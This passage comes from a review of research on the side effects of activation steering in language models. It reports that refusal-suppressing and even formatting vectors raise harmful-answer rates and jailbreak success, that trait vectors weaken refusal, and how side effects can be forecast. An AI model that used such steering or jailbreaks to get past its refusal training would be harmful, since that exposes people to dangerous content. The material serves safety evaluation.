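| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

The researchers then gave the models 400 plainly worded harmful requests and had a separate model judge the answers. With the compliance vector, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 2 per cent to 38.5 per cent. This harm far outweighs any benefit, because the model had refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests before steering. The JSON vector had a smaller effect, raising Llama 2's rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

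Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its refusal training, and some programs generate them automatically. One such program succeeded on 77 per cent of the harmful requests with the unsteered Llama 2, 95 per cent with compliance steering and about 89 per cent with JSON steering. Two other programs, tested on 50 requests, also succeeded more often against the steered model, but the JSON vector added only two successes for one and three for the other, which could easily be chance. The abstract of the conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports the same kind of harm from vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

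The harm from the compliance vector looks on-target, like the drowsiness from older antihistamines. The vector is meant to suppress refusal, and none of its 100 examples marked a refusal as worth keeping.

The JSON vector is harder to classify. Xiong and colleagues propose that safety training works mainly through the first few tokens of a reply, so that a model that starts with an apology goes on to refuse, while one that starts differently tends to answer. Consistent with this, both vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities most at the start of the reply. If the JSON vector weakens refusal because a reply that opens with a curly bracket can't open with an apology, the harm is on-target, since it follows from the formatting the developer wanted.

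Xiong and colleagues also found that steering moves the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, 60.8 per cent of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2 per cent with the JSON vector. For the JSON vector, this would be an off-target effect, because producing JSON doesn't require the model to treat a harmful request as harmless. But such maps distort distances, and the two shares are almost equal even though the compliance vector did far more harm. A better test would be to request JSON in the prompt, without steering. If harmful answers rose just as much, the format itself would be the cause.

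### Three kinds of specificity

A developer would want to catch such harm before release, and whether that happens depends on the tests. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as answering exam questions.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays as it should. A model steered to answer questions about prop knives should still refuse to explain how to make a bomb.
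- Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also holds up under unfamiliar or hostile conditions, such as jailbreaks.

They list twelve earlier works on steering, of which eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity (one only partially), and none tested robustness. The exam that Panickssery and colleagues gave their steered Llama 2 models tested general specificity.

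Goyal and Daumé III steered four models with 2 to 8 billion weights to reduce over-refusal, the refusal of innocent requests. They compared five methods:

- Difference of means is the standard recipe for a steering vector.
- A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sets of activations apart.
- A supervised steering vector starts from any vector and adjusts it until the wanted answers become likely.
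- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector.
- Partial orthogonalization finds one direction for mistaken refusal and another for proper refusal, subtracts some of their overlap from the first, and erases what is left from the model's activations.

The last method protects proper refusal by design. For the other four, the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of good behaviour. They also chose the steering strength that gave the widest gap between compliance with innocent requests and compliance with harmful ones. The results for difference of means were as follows, with safety measured as the share of responses that a separate model did not judge harmful:

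| Model | Innocent requests answered | Exam score (MMLU) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

None of the exam score changes in this table was statistically significant. Arithmetic and fluency also held up, so a developer who tested only unrelated abilities would have approved all four interventions. A test of plain harmful requests might have raised doubts about Llama 3B, but only the jailbreak test showed a large loss of safety in every model.

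A test of unrelated abilities can even reject the wrong intervention. Of all twenty combinations of method and model, only the supervised vector on Qwen did significant damage to general abilities, cutting the exam score from 62 to 33 per cent. It also lost the least safety against jailbreaks, 5 percentage points. Llama 8B lost between 19 and 30 points, depending on the method. (Goyal and Daumé III give this as a drop of 35 to 55 per cent because they express it as a share of the starting value.)

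Their attempts to protect proper refusal made surprisingly little difference. With difference of means, Llama 8B lost 28 points whether or not the examples included the harmful requests. Partial orthogonalization usually led to a somewhat smaller loss than the other methods, but the loss was still between 9 and 25 points.

Goyal and Daumé III also tried steering against a type of hallucination in which a model answers from memory instead of using the text it has been given. In their example, the model is asked who won the American college basketball championship in 1994, and its answer from memory is Arkansas. If the accompanying text names Duke as the winner, the steered model should answer Duke. If there is no text, or the text only mentions that Kentucky won in 1996, it should still answer Arkansas.

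In Llama 8B, steering raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35 per cent to between 52 and 57 per cent. Accuracy without any text barely changed, but accuracy with irrelevant text fell from 46 per cent to between 21 and 25 per cent. In Qwen, it fell from 25 per cent to between 1 and 8 per cent. This harm is almost certainly on-target, because the researchers wanted the model to rely more on the text it was given, and it did so even when the text was irrelevant.

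### One representation for two kinds of refusal

Xiong and colleagues found a large loss of refusal on plain harmful requests, while Goyal and Daumé III found little. The most likely reason for the difference is that Goyal and Daumé III chose their vectors and strengths so that plain harmful requests would still be refused, whereas Xiong and colleagues built their vectors without any harmful examples. Both results are consistent with a simple model of refusal.

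Xiong and colleagues suggest picturing refusal as a threshold on a single score, which measures how far an activation h lies along a direction w that stands for harmfulness. Steering with αv changes the score by α(w·v), the same overlap formula as for any other readout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses everything that scores above 5:

| Request | No steering | Steering lowers the score by 2 | Steering lowers the score by 5 |
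|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a prop knife | 6, refused | 4, answered | 1, answered |
| Harmful request in disguise | 6.5, refused | 4.5, answered | 1.5, answered |
| Plain harmful request | 9, refused | 7, refused | 4, answered |

The smaller push gives the pattern that Goyal and Daumé III found, where plain harmful requests are still refused but disguised ones are answered. The larger push gives the pattern that Xiong and colleagues found. In this model, a cleaner vector would not help, because refusal depends on a single score and the prop knife request scores only slightly differently from the disguised one. Any push that gets the prop knife request answered will probably get the disguised one answered too, so the harm comes through the intended target.

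Some direct evidence supports this account. Goyal and Daumé III plotted activations from one layer of Qwen and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak added lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. This is what we would expect if the jailbreak disguises harmful requests as harmless. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer requests that look harmless will therefore also make it more likely to answer the disguised ones. However, the plot shows only two of thousands of dimensions, and the model may separate disguised requests from harmless ones along another direction.

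In real models, over-refusal and proper refusal probably share only part of their representation. If they shared all of it, Gemma 2B could not have answered 18 percentage points more of the innocent requests while becoming slightly safer on plain harmful ones. Building the compliance vector from better examples might therefore recover some of the lost safety. Xiong and colleagues built it from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, and in preliminary tests this reduced the harm while keeping the benefit. A developer could also include jailbreaks among the examples, but Goyal and Daumé III warn that the protection may not extend to new kinds of attack.

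### Vectors that are not about refusal

Overlap with refusal could also explain harm from vectors built for different purposes. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points, but in the worst example they highlight, a self-awareness vector raised it from 4 to 42 per cent in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Some vectors made models safer, including one for coordinating with other AI systems, which reduced the success of jailbreaks.

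To explain this, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and each steering vector, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made one type of jailbreak more successful. The correlation between cosine similarity and jailbreak success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, but there was none in the smallest.

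These correlations are very strong, but each is based on only about nine vectors per model, judging by the p-value published for the smallest correlation. In the larger test described in the next section, the same similarity failed as a safety check. Li and colleagues also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, which reduced the effect on safety but didn't eliminate it. Overlap with that direction is therefore one cause of the harm, but not the only one.

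A follow-up by two of the same researchers suggests that most of this harm is off-target. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, took vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness and had an optimization procedure search for a better direction to remove from each. It had to restore refusal of harmful requests while preserving the wanted effect and not increasing refusal of innocent requests. The average success rates of harmful requests, most of them with a jailbreak, were:

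| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid only 13 to 45 per cent of the increase. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and left both Qwen models safer than without steering. This overshoot is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the procedure only removes a harmful component. Li and Kasneci designed it to reward refusal even beyond the original level, so the corrected vector may partly act as a safety vector.

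Even so, their result shows that a vector for self-awareness can keep most of the wanted effect without the harm, as (0.8, −0.6) did in the two-dimensional example of overlap. But none of the three vectors was meant to reduce refusal, so the result doesn't show that a cleaner vector would work as well against over-refusal. Li and Kasneci note that models handle harmful and harmless requests through partly shared representations.

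### Side effects on other safety behaviour

A harmless-looking vector can disturb more than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) assembled 18 datasets covering nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgment. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2B, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B. Three methods build the vector from a difference of means, and two from the main directions in which activations vary. They steered to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination and to remove refusal, and each time also measured the other areas.

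Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of the cross-effects, which are changes in behaviours that the steering did not target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts an improvement as much as a harm. Social behaviour and moral and political judgment changed the most, by more than 10 points on average in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points in every case, so a test of reasoning would have missed most of the changes, as in the experiments on over-refusal.

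When Siu and colleagues deliberately removed refusal, sycophancy and needless prolonging of conversations both increased. The effect on sycophancy could well be on-target, since a model that can no longer refuse a request may also be less able to disagree with a user. But the researchers call their analysis descriptive, and they offer superposition only as a candidate explanation for the cross-effects.

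Some of their results point more clearly to off-target effects. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments, shifts reached 28 points to the left and 25 points to the right. If reducing hallucination itself changed a model's politics, we would expect both models to move in the same direction. Of two methods used to stop Llama from inventing facts, one also reduced its contradictions of the text it was given, while the other increased them. The side effect therefore depended on the particular vector, much as the rise in blood pressure came from torcetrapib itself rather than from blocking CETP.

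Siu and colleagues could reduce the cross-effects but not remove them. Their standard procedure rejects any vector that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination worked better, but the cross-effects often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt resembles the kind it is meant for. This gave a better balance between the intended effect and the cross-effects for refusal and hallucination. It did worse for bias, because the relevant prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the steering switched on at the wrong times. When they used conditional steering to stop Llama from contradicting the text it was given, the model still became more biased, got worse at moral judgments, and answered some harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

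## Steering one behaviour and measuring 66 others

Researchers found most of the side effects described so far by testing for ones they already suspected. Even Siu and colleagues, who tested widely, had to choose nine areas in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered models towards one behaviour at a time, from a list of 67, and measured the other 66 each time. A typical steering vector changed between 22 and 33 of the other behaviours. They also tried to predict these changes without steering the model, and partly succeeded.

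### Building the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include using analogies, writing tests for code without being asked, and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They used three open-weight models: Gemma 3 (4 billion weights), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

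Some vectors don't have their intended effect, so the researchers counted a vector as valid only if it significantly moved its target behaviour in the right direction. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model passed. The researchers still measured the behaviours without a valid vector, since steering one behaviour can have a side effect on another that nobody knows how to steer.

A side effect shows up only on prompts that leave room for it. A model asked to fix a sorting function, for instance, has little reason to show empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts each: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks, and requests that sound harmful but may not be. In one prompt from the last set, someone who claims to be testing a client's security asks how a certain attack on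 logins works.

For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote fluent text. They picked five evenly spaced strengths in this range and generated four replies to every prompt at each. With 67 vectors, 96 prompts and 20 replies per prompt, they generated about 128,000 replies per model. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

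To calculate the effect, the researchers fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores against steering strength, averaged the slopes over all prompts, and multiplied the average by the width of the range of strengths. In a hypothetical case where the strength runs from −2 to 2 and the score for giving examples rises from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 0.1 per unit of strength, the width is 4, and the effect is 0.4 points. Because the range includes negative strengths, the effect is the difference between full suppression and full amplification. A developer who goes from no steering to full strength in one direction should expect roughly half that effect.

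Ong and colleagues arrange the effects in what they call the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. In each model, more than 3,000 cells show the effect of a valid vector on some other behaviour. Even if steering had no side effects, testing 3,432 cells at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about 170 apparent effects by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that only about 5 per cent of the reported effects should be false alarms.

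### How common the side effects are

After this correction, between a third and a half of the tested pairs still showed an effect:

| | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steering vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Side effects among the pairs tested | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Average number per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
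| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The effect sizes are not strictly comparable between models, because each model tolerated a different range of steering strengths. The smallest effect the tests could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points in all three models, so the remaining pairs may include many smaller effects.

A user would probably not notice a shift of a quarter of a point in a single reply, but some effects were much larger. One vector was meant to make the smaller Gemma explain its policies clearly when it declines a request. It also added 1.09 points to the model's score for initiative, which means volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for. The number of side effects also varied a lot between vectors. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

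To test whether any large enough push would disturb the model, whatever its direction, the researchers steered along random directions. The scores moved by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, but this check was limited to six cells of the matrix and one random seed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a fuller control with a similar result, though it measured only the intended effect. Random vectors moved the intended behaviour by 0.001 on average, compared with 0.124 for learned vectors of the same length. The side effects therefore seem to depend on the direction of the learned vectors, not only on the size of the push.

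The effects are also reproducible. Ong and colleagues split the prompts into two halves and built a matrix from each. The effects ranked similarly in both matrices, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86.

### One pattern behind many of the effects

A model's thousand or more side effects partly follow a single pattern, which explains about 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix in each of the three models. The pattern assigns one number to each vector and one to each measured behaviour, and its contribution to a side effect is the product of the two. If a vector has the number 2, giving examples has 0.3 and giving minimal answers has −0.2, the pattern contributes 0.6 to the vector's effect on giving examples and −0.4 to its effect on giving minimal answers.

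The behaviours with high positive numbers are initiative, giving examples, and building up background knowledge before the main idea. Those with negative numbers include minimal answers and punchy advertising copy. The pattern is therefore a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. Allowing for the smaller patterns, the researchers estimate that the matrix has about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for matrices made by shuffling the same numbers.

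The pattern does not seem to arise simply because the judge gives longer replies higher scores on many behaviours. When Ong and colleagues subtracted from each score the part predicted by the reply's length, the pattern remained as dominant as before. They also looked at replies from the unsteered models, where the strongest pattern in the scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variance. That figure would have been much higher if the 67 behaviour scores mostly measured long-windedness. Still, the vectors that push hardest along the pattern also lengthen replies most, probably because they make the model elaborate by adding real content, such as examples and next steps.

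The same trade-off appears with ordinary prompts, without any steering. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to be concise, friendly, expert or one of nine other things, and had a judge compare each reply with one written without such a request. Replies from models told to be concise were judged more expert than the neutral reply in only 25.6 per cent of comparisons, and more helpful in 23.2 per cent. Because no steering vector was involved, the loss of apparent expertise seems to come from concision itself, at least as these models produce it. If a vector for concision had the same effect, that effect would probably be on-target, and a cleaner vector would not remove it.

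Some cross-effects come from the way researchers build the vector. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) describes a vector for one component of empathy that reduced another component by 0.12 in a Llama model. The positive and negative examples used to build the vector also differed in the other components of empathy. When the examples were matched on those components, the reduction shrank to 0.05, so more than half of this side effect was off-target. The evidence comes from a single run in one model, and the confidence interval for the improvement, 0.005 to 0.135, almost includes zero. Ong and colleagues did not try to separate on-target from off-target effects, so nobody knows how much of the cross-effects in their matrices is off-target.

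For 43 to 50 per cent of the individual side effects, most of the change comes from something other than the trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. In the two Gemma models, safety behaviours depend on this trade-off less than other behaviours do, while in Qwen it explains about 60 per cent of the effects on safety behaviours. A developer who kept the length and detail of replies constant would still see many side effects, including, in some models, most of the effects on safety.

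### Side effects that change sign when the roles are swapped

In the judge's instructions, thoroughness means covering every relevant aspect of what the user asked, and uncertainty disclosure means telling the user how confident the model is and what it doesn't know. Ong and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma disclosed more uncertainty when they steered it towards thoroughness, but became less thorough when they steered it towards disclosing uncertainty.

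They don't explain this, but a possible reason is that a model that tries to cover everything will also mention the gaps in its knowledge. A model that dwells on its doubts, however, may commit to fewer claims and leave parts of the question unanswered. Human behaviour can work the same way. Exercise makes people tired, but tiring people doesn't make them exercise.

Such reversals are fairly common. When two behaviours significantly affect each other, the effects have opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs (39 pairs in the smaller Gemma, 95 in the larger one and 53 in Qwen). Noise could produce some false reversals, so the researchers retested each pair with a stricter method that required both effects to be significant in their own direction. All 39 pairs passed in the smaller Gemma, as did 89 of the 90 with enough data in the larger one and 46 of the 53 in Qwen.

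Cho and colleagues report two examples using prompts instead of steering. When they asked Llama 3 to be efficient, its replies were more helpful than the neutral ones in only 29 per cent of comparisons. When they asked it to be helpful, its replies were more efficient in 59 per cent. Curiosity and empathy showed the same kind of reversal. These are two of only five pairs, which the researchers picked because the side effects were surprising. They can't be used to estimate how common reversals are, but they do suggest that reversals are not limited to steering vectors.

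### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

Comparing the steering vectors of two behaviours is a quick way to guess whether steering one will affect the other. The usual measure, cosine similarity, requires no steering and almost no computation. But it is symmetric, so its value for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure is the same whichever one is steered.

Any symmetric measure must therefore make the same prediction for both effects. Suppose that steering A raises B by 0.3 points and steering B lowers A by 0.2. Any nonzero prediction then has the wrong sign for one of the two effects. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is their average, 0.05, which is wrong by 0.25 points in both cases.

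Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts side effects overall by setting aside one behaviour at a time, fitting a line relating similarity to side effects for the rest, and using it to predict the effects involving the missing behaviour. Cosine similarity explained 6 per cent of the variance in the smaller Gemma, 1 per cent in the larger one and 19 per cent in Qwen. They also tried several variants, including one that gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The best result in any model was 23 per cent. That figure overstates how well the method predicts side effects, because the best variant differed between models and the researchers could identify it only by comparing the predictions with the measured side effects.

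Asymmetry can't fully explain such poor results, since about three quarters or more of the mutual effects share a sign. Cosine similarity also compares two steering vectors, whereas a side effect depends on how the second behaviour shows up in the activations after later layers have processed the change. The direction that induces a behaviour may differ from the direction that reveals it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed from one behaviour's vector the part that lay along another's, and steering with the remainder could still induce the other behaviour. This is direct evidence that overlap between steering vectors is not the only cause of side effects.

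Steering a model toward one trait does sometimes also shift a trait with a similar vector. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, and steering a model to be nervous also made it somewhat more careless. But a developer can't tell from similarity alone which pairs will behave this way. The distance between a vector's positive and negative examples is also easy to compute, but in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested 50 behaviours, it did not predict how well steering changed even the intended behaviour.

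Cosine similarity matters most in practice as a safety check, where a developer compares a new vector with the model's refusal direction and worries only if the two overlap. Li and colleagues had found that this similarity predicted the success of one type of jailbreak very well, but it did not predict changes in refusal in the larger set of vectors studied by Ong and colleagues. If the check worked, vectors that point towards refusal would make the model refuse more, giving a clearly positive correlation. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, none distinguishable from zero.

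Both groups tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the conflict. A more likely explanation is that Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks for a few vectors, while Ong and colleagues scored the strictness of refusal for about 50 vectors, on prompts that were mostly harmless and included no jailbreaks. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction may be informative about jailbreaks but not about refusal in ordinary conversation. Either way, low similarity isn't good evidence that a vector is safe.

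### Following the push through the model

Ong and colleagues' own method replaces the comparison of two steering vectors with a rough simulation of what happens between the steered layer and a layer four or five steps later. It needs no steered text and works as follows:

1. Generate one or two thousand ordinary replies. Record the activations at both layers, and have the judge score every reply on all 67 behaviours.
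2. For each behaviour, fit a linear probe r. This is a direction in the later layer, chosen so that an activation's position along it predicts the judge's score for that behaviour.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one.
4. To forecast the effect of a steering vector v, compute Wv, the shift that the push should cause at the later layer. Then compute ⟨Wv, r⟩, the inner product of this shift with the probe.

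A positive result means that steering should amplify the behaviour, and a negative one that it should suppress it.

In two dimensions, let the steering vector for behaviour A be v = (1, 0), and let the probe for behaviour B be r = (0, 1). The two are at right angles, so their inner product is zero and a direct comparison predicts no side effect. Now suppose that the layers in between copy half of the first number into the second, so that W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5). The forecast is

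⟨Wv, r⟩ = 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Steering A should therefore amplify B, even though the original push did not point towards B at all.

The same example can show how a reversal arises. Let the steering vector for B be (0, 1), which W leaves as it is, and let the probe for A be (1, −0.3), so that a shift along the second axis slightly lowers the score for A:

| | Shift at the later layer | Probe | Forecast | Similarity of the two steering vectors |
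|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of steering A on B | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | +0.5 | 0 |
| Effect of steering B on A | (0, 1) | (1, −0.3) | −0.3 | 0 |

The two forecasts can differ because each behaviour has two directions, a steering vector that causes it and a probe that detects it, and each forecast uses a different combination of them. A behaviour needs only a probe to be forecast as a side effect, so the method also covers behaviours that researchers haven't learned to steer.

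A matrix is a drastic simplification of several layers of a language model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives the standard justification that any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance. If the push is small, the change in a later quantity is close to the size of the push times a fixed slope. The approximation may break down with a larger push.

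The matrix W comes from ordinary text, so it captures which activations tend to occur together, which may differ from what happens when one of them is changed artificially. Ong and colleagues checked this by steering the models and giving the probes the real shift instead of the predicted one. For new steering vectors, this made the forecasts more accurate in the larger Gemma but slightly less accurate in the other two models. W is therefore good enough for this purpose, and most of the remaining error comes from the probes, which were trained to detect behaviours in ordinary text and may be less accurate on the unusual activations that steering produces.

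### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects it had no access to. For each steered behaviour, they ranked the measured effects from the strongest amplification to the strongest suppression and compared this order with the forecast. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relation. The averages for new steering vectors were:

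| Method | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Best variant of cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector compared directly with the probe | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Real shift after steering, read by the same probes | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
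| Estimated limit set by noise in the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When the measured behaviour was the unfamiliar one, the forecast's correlations were 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37. The forecast beat plain cosine similarity in all six comparisons, five of them by a statistically significant margin. But the correlations are low compared with the limit set by noise, so the method misses most of what could be predicted. These figures also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that a probe could detect reliably in ordinary text. For all 67 behaviours, the correlations fall to between 0.16 and 0.30.

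Copying the side effects of a similar vector works better than any of the true forecasts, although someone must have measured that vector already. The researchers chose the most similar vector by cosine similarity. This is a better use of cosine similarity than assuming that steering one behaviour will amplify another with a similar vector, an assumption that fails. Two vectors that point the same way undergo the same processing in later layers, so they should have similar side effects on everything else, even if steering one of the two behaviours doesn't amplify the other.

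For a developer, the sign of a large side effect may matter more than the exact order of the effects. Ong and colleagues examined the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects. The forecast had the right sign in 68 per cent of them in the smaller Gemma, 78 per cent in the larger one and 71 per cent in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50 to 58 per cent.

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to side effects in general, but in the cases where it predicts the largest effects, it gets the sign right about as often as the more elaborate forecast (66, 75 and 67 per cent of the time). The difference between the two methods on matched cases was indistinguishable from zero. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks the full set of side effects better and covers behaviours without a valid steering vector.

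When the forecast flags an effect that is actually large, it predicts the right sign in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. But the top tenth of predictions includes only 18 to 23 per cent of the large effects. A developer who flags half of all cases catches 62 to 69 per cent of them, but then has to check so many behaviours that the forecast saves much less work.

### Which behaviours move, and how far

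The forecast is worse at predicting how large a side effect will be, because size depends mostly on which behaviour is measured. Some behaviours change under almost any steering vector. The measured behaviour alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in effect size, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for the steering vector alone.

A developer who has measured the side effects of several vectors in a model can list the five behaviours that moved most on average. For a new vector, 42 to 54 per cent of the behaviours on such a list show large side effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent of the five behaviours at the top of the forecast. It would therefore be sensible to measure the behaviours on the list directly and use the forecast for the direction in which others are likely to move. The forecast doesn't give the size of a side effect in points on the judge's scale, so it can't show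 that the effect will stay below an acceptable level.

Duan independently found that side effects are partly predictable with a different kind of steering vector, taken from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each active only occasionally and each with a direction that can be used for steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan tried to predict, before any steering, how many other features each one would disturb. The rank correlations between predicted and measured disturbance ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. In Llama 8B, features predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less disturbance, relative to their effect on the output, than features predicted to be messy.

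This task is simpler than Ong and colleagues' forecast because it covers only how much a vector disturbs the model, not which behaviours will change or in what direction. Even so, no single property was the best predictor in every model. In GPT-2, an old and small model, the best predictor was crowding, meaning how closely a feature's direction overlaps with its nearest neighbours. This result would be expected from superposition. In Llama, it was how strongly the feature's direction affects the next-token scores. In Gemma 2B, side effects were harder to predict by any method.

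Linear forecasts can also help people design better steering vectors. According to *STR* (2026), Chalnev and colleagues (2024) learned a linear model of how steering vectors affect the features of a sparse autoencoder, then used it to construct vectors that raise one feature while disturbing the others less.

All of Ong and colleagues' results depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as thorough, empathetic or cautious. A second model from a different company gave largely similar scores (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models can misjudge replies in the same way. The human check was weak. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but started from ratings that a language model had drafted. Agreement with the judge met the researchers' own standard for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity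 for novices and the use of analogies. Initiative, which appears in several of the largest side effects, was not among the four.

The three models are also small, with at most 12 billion weights. The trade-off between elaborate and terse replies appears in all of them, but the vectors with the most side effects differ between models. Anyone who wants to steer another model will have to measure its side effects, or at least collect enough ordinary text from it to fit new probes and a new W.

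## How side effects grow with steering strength

Most drugs do nothing useful below a certain dose and too much harm above a higher one. The range between these doses is called the therapeutic window. Warfarin's window is narrow. Too little leaves a patient at risk of clots and too much causes bleeding, so doctors test the blood regularly and adjust the dose. Steering strength has a similar window, from the lowest strength that produces the wanted behaviour to the highest that doesn't do unacceptable damage to the rest of the model. The cross-effect matrix can't show where this window lies, because each cell summarises a range of strengths in one number. To find it, researchers have to measure benefit and harm separately at each strength.

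In 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, an early study of side effects in which Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues tried to reduce social bias by steering. Later researchers cite it as evidence that steering one concept can alter others. Newer studies cover many more methods and measure more kinds of harm.

### Nineteen steering methods against a prompt

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the broadest comparisons so far. It uses a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Nineteen of the methods are forms of activation steering, two are ways of prompting, and two are kinds of fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training.

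The task was to make a model include a given concept in its answers. For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers to the same instructions, with the concept in only one answer of each pair. Most of the steering methods ran at 14 strengths.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears in the answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects, including relevance, fluency, exam knowledge, mathematics, social bias, harmful answers and needless refusals. The other three measure how well steering carries over to new languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

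To compare methods, Yang and colleagues express each of eleven side effects as a share of its scale, then average them into a composite. The fluency scale spans 2 points, so a fall from 1.8 to 1.6 counts as 0.1. A fall in exam accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent also counts as 0.1. A composite side effect of 0.1 means the eleven metrics worsened by an average of a tenth of their range.

Concept expression and side effects generally grew together as steering strength increased. A-PSR, a learned method that acts at every layer and adapts its strength to each token, raised concept expression by 1.2 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Both the concept expression and the side effects were greater than with a prompt. In both models, every steering method that produced stronger concept expression than the better of the two prompting methods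 also had larger composite side effects.

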